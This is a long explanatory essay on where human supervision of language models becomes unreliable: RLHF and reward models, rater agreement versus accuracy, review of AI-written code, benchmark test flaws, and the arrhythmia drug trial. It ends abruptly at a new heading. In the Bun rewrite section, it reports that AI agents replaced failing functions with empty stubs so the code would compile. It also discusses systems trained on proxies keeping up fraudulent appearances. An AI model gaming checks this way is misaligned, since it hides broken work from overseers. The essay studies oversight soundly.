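# Where human supervision of language models becomes unreliable: complex code, experimental medicine and contested philosophical questions

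## How human judgements train a model, and when a rater is reliable

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model is fluent but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers usually then have people judge its answers and use an algorithm to adjust it towards the answers those people preferred. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described it as the main way of preparing language models for release. The method works only as well as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can for most everyday requests, but it is much less clear that they can when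 the answer is a program too long to read, a claim about a treatment that nobody has yet tried on enough patients, or a position on a moral question that philosophers have disputed for centuries.

### From ratings to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team used a screening test to choose and hire about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

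The team then sampled four to nine answers to each prompt from its models, and a rater (anyone who judges a model's answers, here one of the contractors) ranked them from best to worst. Four answers give six pairwise comparisons and nine give 36, so the rater produces a fair amount of data from a single reading of the prompt. Ranking also means the rater doesn't have to give each answer a numerical score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had tried an early version of the method on GPT-2 and found, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

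People cannot rate every answer that training requires. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models went through two million practice answers, against about 60,000 human judgements. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would think. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. In InstructGPT the gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

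$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training fits the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the raters' comparisons, so a confident wrong prediction raises the average most.

In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is, in its basic form,

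$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood after imitating the contractors. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without it the model could wander off to strange answers of a sort that no rater ever saw, where the reward model's predictions mean little. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and go round again.

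The procedure worked very well by its own measure. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. But $y_w$ in the formula is the answer the rater preferred, and no term represents whether that answer is correct. As Casper and colleagues point out, the reward model learns human approval, and training can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

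Developers also use human judgement to evaluate the finished model. The main metric for InstructGPT was again raters' preferences, on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because a good result shows that the model fits the raters but not that their ratings capture what anybody wanted. Their own summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. One explanation they offer is that some raters checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

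Human judgement also enters less directly. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes the older practice in which experts label cases in advance and developers compare the model's output with the labels. Many developers now use another AI model as the grader, but the usual argument for trusting that grader is that it agrees with people. On one benchmark, GPT-4 matched human judgements 85% of the time, while humans matched each other 81% of the time. The clear exception is a task whose result a machine can test. A function for the greatest common divisor is wrong if it returns anything but 5 for 15 and 20, regardless of anyone's opinion.

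### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

A rater is reliable on a kind of question if their verdicts usually match the ground truth, which is whether the answer is correct regardless of what any rater thinks. The rater's accuracy is the share of their verdicts that match. A false approval is a verdict that a wrong answer is right. False approvals should be counted separately because they matter especially in training, where they lead the reward model to give high scores to similar wrong answers.

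Agreement is how often raters give the same verdict as each other. It is far easier to measure than accuracy, since it needs no answer key, and it is what developers most often report. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two raters both approve the same eight, including all five right ones:

| | Both raters approve | Both raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (5) | 5 | 0 |
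| Wrong answers (5) | 3 | 2 |

The raters agree with each other on all ten answers, but their accuracy is only 70%. They correctly approve the five right answers and reject two of the wrong ones, but they approve the other three wrong answers, a false approval rate of 60%. A developer who saw only the agreement rate would think the ratings were excellent.

More refined measures of agreement do not detect a mistake that both raters share. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, explains that raw percentages overstate the reliability of raters who would often agree by luck, and that coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. Kappa is $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater in the example approves 80% of the answers, so $P_e$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and kappa is $0.32/0.32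 = 1$, a perfect score despite the shared mistake.

Now suppose the same two raters each make three mistakes, but on different answers. Each is still 70% accurate, yet they agree on only four answers out of ten. Their disagreements are useful because they show which answers need another look. When two people give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus half the rate of disagreement. Frequent disagreement therefore rules out high average accuracy, but raters who usually agree could have almost any level of accuracy.

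The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. If every comparison had one right answer, the first group's average accuracy could have been at most about 86%, but the agreement rate doesn't establish a useful minimum. The reward model's reported accuracy of 72.4% also measures agreement, since it is how often the model predicted raters' preferences.

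Agreement is easily confused with accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured "labeler accuracy" by comparing raters' choices with the researchers' own, and reported 73%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. The higher agreement doesn't show whether discussion exposed real errors or the more persuasive colleague won. Using the researchers' judgement as the standard is reasonable for summaries, where it may be as close to a ground truth as anyone can get, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a drug works.

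Raters' confidence can also be a poor guide to whether they are correct. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 alongside 384 ratings. Their average confidence was 3.58 when they were correct and 3.46 when they were not, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, which was not distinguishable from zero. Their familiarity with the subject predicted correctness no better. Across 2,530 ratings by junior raters, the correlation between confidence and correctness was detectable but still tiny, at 0.095. This is one study of one kind of judgement, and confidence may well track accuracy better elsewhere, but a developer cannot assume that it does.

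A rater's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate but has approved every wrong answer.

### How the worry developed

The concern that people might not be able to supervise what they train is older than chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated it mainly as a problem of how long careful evaluation takes. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training run, so the designer relies on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on those. Amodei and colleagues called this problem "scalable oversight" and hoped to combine rare, careful inspections with frequent,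 quick ones.

That hope assumes that careful inspection would give the right answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, considered tasks where it might not. They distinguished tasks that an algorithm can score, such as a board game, and tasks that a person can score from tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough of such a task to judge how well it is going. Years of economic growth might eventually show whether a policy was sound, but this feedback is very slow. They warned that a system trained hard on a quicker substitute, such as user satisfaction, might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances. Their remedy was to break large questions into smaller ones that a person can handle.

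The definition had shifted accordingly by 2022, when *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, listed the cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others that gives some evidence that they are separate, since people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

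The best-known illustration comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. They accepted that RLHF is very effective where raters can tell good behaviour from bad, but imagined an assistant, more capable than any person, that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user intended, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering questions about it honestly. The researchers expected an outmatched supervisor's mistakes to depend on the particular question instead of being spread evenly across questions, and so to be harder to correct for than random errors.

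### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether AI agents could take over AI safety research. It places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from Leike. A task is crisp if success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks, such as saying what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ on them.

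People can reliably judge some tasks that have no clear criteria of success. Hardly anyone could write a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, but people are very good at seeing one. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when it lacks clear criteria and "human judgement is systematically flawed" on it. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it on little evidence, and physicists gave it up only after experiment and then special relativity exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that supervision needs some other safeguard wherever that kind of correction would come too late.

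The definition joins two conditions, "without clear evaluation criteria" and "human judgement is systematically flawed", and a task can meet one without the other. A very large program may have clear criteria, and engineers who checked all of it might well agree on the verdict, but nobody checks all of it. A new drug can also have a clear criterion, such as whether patients who take it live longer. Programs and drugs therefore fit the second condition much better than the first, while disputed moral questions can fit both.

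### Three reasons why judgement fails

What keeps a rater from the ground truth differs across the three domains. With a large program, the obstacle is time. A skilled reviewer with enough hours could work out much of the answer from the code, but a rater with twenty minutes has to judge by appearances. With an experimental treatment, the obstacle is missing evidence. A rater could have unlimited time and every published paper and still not know the answer, because the observation that would settle the matter has not been made yet. With a contested philosophical question, there is no agreed standard of correctness, so more time or data may not resolve the dispute. Even "accuracy" is hard to define here, because people disagree about what the rater's verdicts should match, and some philosophers doubt that there is anything for them to match.

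Money and better tools help when answers are expensive to check. When the facts are not yet known, only a trial or the passage of time can supply them. None of these remedies does much when there is no standard for judging an answer, although they can clear up the factual claims on which a moral argument rests.

Real tasks often combine these difficulties. Christiano and colleagues' example of economic policy involves more data than one person can absorb and consequences that take years to appear. People also disagree about how to weigh growth against equality. Software that ranks patients for an organ transplant could be too long to audit, rely on uncertain survival estimates, and apply a disputed idea of fairness.

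Some questions in these fields are easy to judge, such as whether a short function with good tests is correct, how many patients a published trial enrolled, or whether a philosophical argument has an obvious logical gap. A rater's reliability depends on the kind of question, and an average over a whole field can hide poor performance on the hard ones. A rater who correctly judges 98% of ninety easy answers and 40% of ten hard ones still scores about 92% overall.

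## Large programs: correctness that could be checked but costs too much to check

A program can only be correct relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification sets out which inputs the program has to handle and which outputs are acceptable for each of them. Write $\text{Pre}(x)$ for "$x$ is an input the program has to handle" and $\text{Post}(x,y)$ for "$y$ is an acceptable output for $x$". A program $P$ is then correct if

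$$\forall x:\ \text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \big(P \text{ finishes on } x \text{ and } \text{Post}(x, P(x))\big)$$

Checking takes so much work because the "for all $x$" at the front covers every possible input. Testing can find errors, but it can't show that the program is right unless it covers all of them. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about $10^{22}$ years to finish. In practice, people read the code, try a few inputs and decide whether they trust it, and raters who judge a model's code have little other evidence.

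### A short function that looks right

Django is a popular toolkit for building websites in Python. It once checked new usernames against a pattern, roughly like this:

```python
def valid_username(name):
    return re.search(r"^[\w.@+-]+$", name) is not None
```

The function should accept names that consist entirely of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The square brackets list the permitted characters, the plus sign after them asks for one or more, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the name. Five tests give these results:

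| Name | Should the function accept it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| `alice` | Yes | Yes |
| `alice.smith` | Yes | Yes |
| `alice smith` | No | No |
| (empty) | No | No |
| `alice` followed by a line break | No | Yes |

In a Python regular expression, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a line break at the end. A username check that relies on `$` would therefore let somebody register as "alice" plus a line break, and on most pages that name would look like the real alice's. The fix, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

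Anyone who thinks of the line break can confirm the bug in a few seconds, but most people wouldn't think of it, and nothing in the first four tests suggests it.

### Failures that no single passage reveals

Larger programs can fail in ways that don't show up in any one function. This happened with Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, when its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes many of the agents' mistakes.

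In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that closes connections. The library frees that memory itself after it finishes closing the connection a moment later. But Rust frees the block as soon as the surrounding section of code ends, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed, then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, and to see the problem a reader has to know how the library behaves, which means knowing code that is somewhere else. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, which makes more than a million pairs that could in principle interact, although most don't.

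Other mistakes depended on the input or the build settings. One function crashed if a certain kind of text contained an odd number of bytes. Another piece of code put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users.

Bugs that depend on timing are even harder to check for. When a program runs two sequences of just ten steps each at once, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. One crash in the old Zig version occurred only if the part that cleans up memory read a value while another part was halfway through writing it. A test may pass thousands of times before that happens.

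An ordinary bug is less worrying if few inputs trigger it, but that is much less reassuring for a security flaw, because an attacker will search for those inputs. Some failures break a rule that nobody wrote down, such as that an employee can't book a negative number of days off.

### What reviewers catch

That last example comes from an experiment in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The reviewers included 105 people with at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted one of two security flaws in the code and did not mention security in the instructions.

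One version contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known flaw in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, allowing the user to add their own commands. The other version did not check the range of a number entered by the user, who could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

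| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Checking all outside input would have prevented both flaws. Reviewers can recognise SQL injection by how the code looks, but to find the unchecked number they have to imagine someone entering minus five. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and only 76 of the 146 reviewers found it. Those 76 were not detectably better than the others at finding the vulnerability, so carelessness is unlikely to be the only reason reviewers missed it.

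The follow-up study *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much reviewers' success depends on what they are looking for. Its 150 participants reviewed a code change with two planted flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method. Participants asked to focus on security were an estimated eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the list was tailored to the flaws in that change.

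Many of these reviewers evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. A rater asked which of two programs is better is in much the same position as the group without instructions. A developer can ask raters to look for security flaws, and probably should, but that only helps with the kinds of failure the developer has thought to name. It is also unclear how well the detection rates carry over to real work. Participants had no stake in the result and didn't know the codebase, which should make them worse than a project's own reviewers, but they had only about 140 lines to read.

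People wrote the code in both experiments. Code from a model may be harder to judge, because it lacks some of the usual signs of carelessness. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that the AI-generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk vulnerabilities. That is a problem for anyone who takes tidiness as a sign of safety, though the models are now old and the vulnerability rates may well have changed.

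People may also be less careful about security when they use a model to write code. Perry and colleagues found in 2022 that people who programmed with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code, contrary to the evidence.

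### When the code arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before somebody merges it into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

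The company more or less hit its target. By the end AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number had grown to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
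| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that went in without one quadrupled, from about 61 to 245.

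This company therefore came to accept code on the basis of AI reviews and approvals that left no record of what the approver had looked at. The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. A silent approval can follow careful reading, but reviewers probably did not have time to read all of those changes properly.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. A growing volume of new work lowers the share of reversals even if their number stays the same, and neither measure captures slow damage to the code's maintainability. Reversals also depend on somebody noticing the fault, and in the username example, Django could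 have run for a long time before anyone did.

Reviewers at the company did scrutinize AI code. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments after the target was announced and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although projects merged the agents' work faster.

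Public data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, doesn't settle whether people check AI code less than human code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human code. It also found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if the person who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author, and there is a decent case for either.

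In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. This gap is also fragile, since it vanished when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI, which looks more like general overload than special trust in machines. AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the workload. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers had about 10% more pull requests to review after their projects adopted one.

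The port of Bun to Rust is a more extreme case, because reading all of it was never a realistic option. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, worked on the translation at a time, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the first full draft took about two days. None of it worked yet, and the agents spent the rest of the 11 days before Sumner merged it getting it to compile and pass its tests. The merge added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 84 working weeks to read at 300 lines an hour.

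Sumner's strongest reason for accepting the new version was Bun's existing test suite, which ran on it unchanged because engineers had written the tests in TypeScript. On Linux the suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. At least two copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but far from all of it, and spent part of his effort checking that the reviewing agents caught the discrepancies they should.

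Sumner also watched the process. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, the agents began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He noticed, added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

The new version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all now fixed. It also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Sumner's report isn't neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model. The count also includes only the regressions found so far. The program does run, though. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his machine, which suggests that the new version is in use on a very large number of computers.

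The work seems to have gone well overall, but few tasks have such good conditions. The agents had a working program to copy and tests built through years of earlier effort. A model that writes a new program from a paragraph of instructions has no such program or tests.

### Tests in place of reading

Tests are attractive because once someone has written one, a machine can apply it to any number of programs. Developers use tests to train coding models and to compare them. The best-known comparison has been SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and has to write a patch, a small set of changes that fixes the problem. The grader then runs the tests that came with the original human fix, none of which the model has seen. Some of these tests fail before the fix and should pass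 afterwards, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

In March 2026, researchers published a study of whether the maintainers of these projects would accept the patches that pass. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave reasons.

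Because reviewers are inconsistent, the researchers needed a baseline. Among the models' patches they mixed 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even on this adjusted scale, the automated grader's pass rates were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The researchers also estimated how long a task, in human working time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, although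 such estimates are uncertain because most of the problems are of similar length.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, so the gap overstates how often code that didn't work passed the tests. But they rejected others for breaking other code or failing to solve the reported problem. If the maintainers were right, those patches passed the tests despite being faulty.

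The study has other limits. The models had one attempt at each patch, whereas human contributors can normally revise theirs after criticism. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. They also ignored the normal requirement that a patch include its own tests, which favoured the models. There was weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the tests' pass rate, but it disappeared when the analysis included only models that had been the best of their time. Newer models may well do better with maintainers, but the study doesn't show by how much.

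Each of those 47 patches had already passed the project's review, yet a maintainer of the same project accepted only 68% of them. If every patch had one right verdict, two conflicting verdicts couldn't both be correct, so the original and new decisions could have been right at most 84% of the time on average. The reviewers were experts on their own project's code, and the changes averaged only about 17 lines.

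The third of verdicts that were reversed were not necessarily blunders. The maintainers rated the human patches on average as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, and with only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to about 80%. Because all 47 patches had been accepted before, the exercise measures only how often experts reject work that others approved. It doesn't measure how often they approve work that is wrong, which matters more for training.

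Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct patch failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

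Expert screening had missed all of this. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 93 developers had checked the problems, three for each one, to remove unfair tests. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty, even if every problem outside the sample is fine.

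Some of the problems outside OpenAI's sample probably have faulty tests too. OpenAI sampled problems that a model was failing, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. This method mostly misses tests that let bad code through, because those produce passes. A pass can also mislead because some models had seen the original fixes during training. One recalled a setting that the tests checked for but the description didn't require, and passing such a test reflects memory more than skill.

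OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time the reviewers also recorded tests that checked too little and so could pass incomplete fixes. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers' figure is more than twice the agents', so neither should be relied on heavily.

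Having a model write the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that model-written tests run and pass but catch fewer faults than tests written by people. It cites one study and two industry reports, from CodeRabbit and Veracode. Both companies sell tools for checking code and benefit if people think unchecked AI code is dangerous, so their reports add little to the study's evidence. The claim is still plausible, because a model's mistake about what the code should do can easily carry over into its tests.

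### What a proof adds

Formal verification replaces testing on a sample of inputs with a proof that covers all of them. Someone writes the specification in a logical language, and then a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow, so the rater doesn't have to read the proof or trust its author. This is a large advantage over reading or testing the code when the model that wrote it is more capable than the rater.

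But the rater still has to read the specification. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the list that the program returns. An obvious specification is

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

A program that ignores its input and returns a list of zeros meets this specification, and a checker would accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Most programmers would spot that omission because they know what sorting is. A similar omission is much harder to spot in the specification of a payroll system, which may have hundreds of rules. If someone had specified the username check as "accept whatever matches this pattern", a proof would have succeeded despite the line-break bug.

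A proof also rests on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the hardware and any libraries it calls. Rust offers a limited example. Its compiler rules out certain memory errors, including the use of freed memory, which was Sumner's main reason for the move. The guarantee doesn't cover passages marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for preventing these errors. Programmers often use such passages to call code in another language, and they make up about 4% of the new Bun. Most of the 19 regressions had nothing to do with memory. They came from lines that look alike in Zig and Rust but behave differently, and the compiler could not check which behaviour was intended.

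Reviewers have the same problem if nobody tells them what the program is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which AI reviewers checked five short functions, each with one planted bug. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all of them every time. When spotting the bug required knowing the particular business, and the reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. The samples are tiny, but it is hard to see how any reviewer, human or machine, could reliably notice a breach of a rule they didn't know.

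Somebody therefore has to decide what the program should do, and that decision can't be derived from a proof. The Bun port used an existing program as the specification, so it relied on decisions made when that program was written. The old Zig code had an error that could make it write one position past the end of a list. The agents copied the error, and proving that the two versions behaved identically would have required them to do so.

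## Experimental treatments: claims that only a trial can settle

Anyone with enough time could have looked for the faults in the Rust version of Bun, because the evidence was in the code and the libraries it called. But a claim about a new drug depends on what happens to patients who haven't taken it yet.

Physicians are the obvious people to rate such claims, but a physician who approves an answer recommending a new treatment could mean several things. They could mean that the treatment's mechanism is plausible given what biologists know about the body, that published studies support the answer and none contradicts it, or that patients who receive the treatment do better than they would have without it.

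Medical training prepares a cardiologist to judge how a drug acts on heart muscle and to assess the studies of it. But nobody can tell from a single patient whether the drug works, because that patient either takes it or doesn't, and some patients recover anyway. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't can also mislead, because doctors may give a new drug mainly to healthier patients. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so the groups are alike on average in every other way. If their results then differ by more than luck would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

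A few treatments work so dramatically that doctors hardly need a trial. Most effects are much smaller, and a drug can also act on the body in ways nobody has thought of.

### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, many people have ventricular ectopy, which is extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors regarded these beats as a warning of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. Researchers tried to test this in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Wiki Journal Club their studies were too small to be conclusive.

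The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was large enough. Its investigators first gave each patient one or more drugs to see whether the extra beats would stop, and they randomised only the patients in whom a drug had suppressed them. By the one measure available in advance, then, the treatment had already succeeded in everyone who entered the main trial. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients over an average of ten months:

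| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. An individual doctor would have been unlikely to notice, because among 20 such patients they could expect 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Fainting, heart failure, angina and further heart attacks were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so there were no milder warning signs either.

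The count of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about because it is quicker or easier to obtain. Recording someone's heartbeat takes a day or so, while comparing death rates takes hundreds of patients and many months. A surrogate is only useful if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome. It isn't enough that people with more extra beats die more often, because a badly damaged heart might cause both the beats and the deaths, and suppressing the beats wouldn't repair the damage.

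If that had been the only explanation, the drugs would not have changed the death rate. It more than doubled, so the drugs must have caused harm themselves, and in 1991 the investigators still didn't know how.

A rater in 1985 would probably have given high marks to an answer that recommended these drugs for heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats. The mechanism was plausible, the drugs suppressed the beats, and no adequate trial suggested otherwise. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results "especially surprising", partly because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. A stricter rater might have marked the answer down because nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. But no rater could have known that the drugs caused deaths, and a panel of cardiologists who shared the theory might well have approved the answer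 unanimously.

### Equipoise

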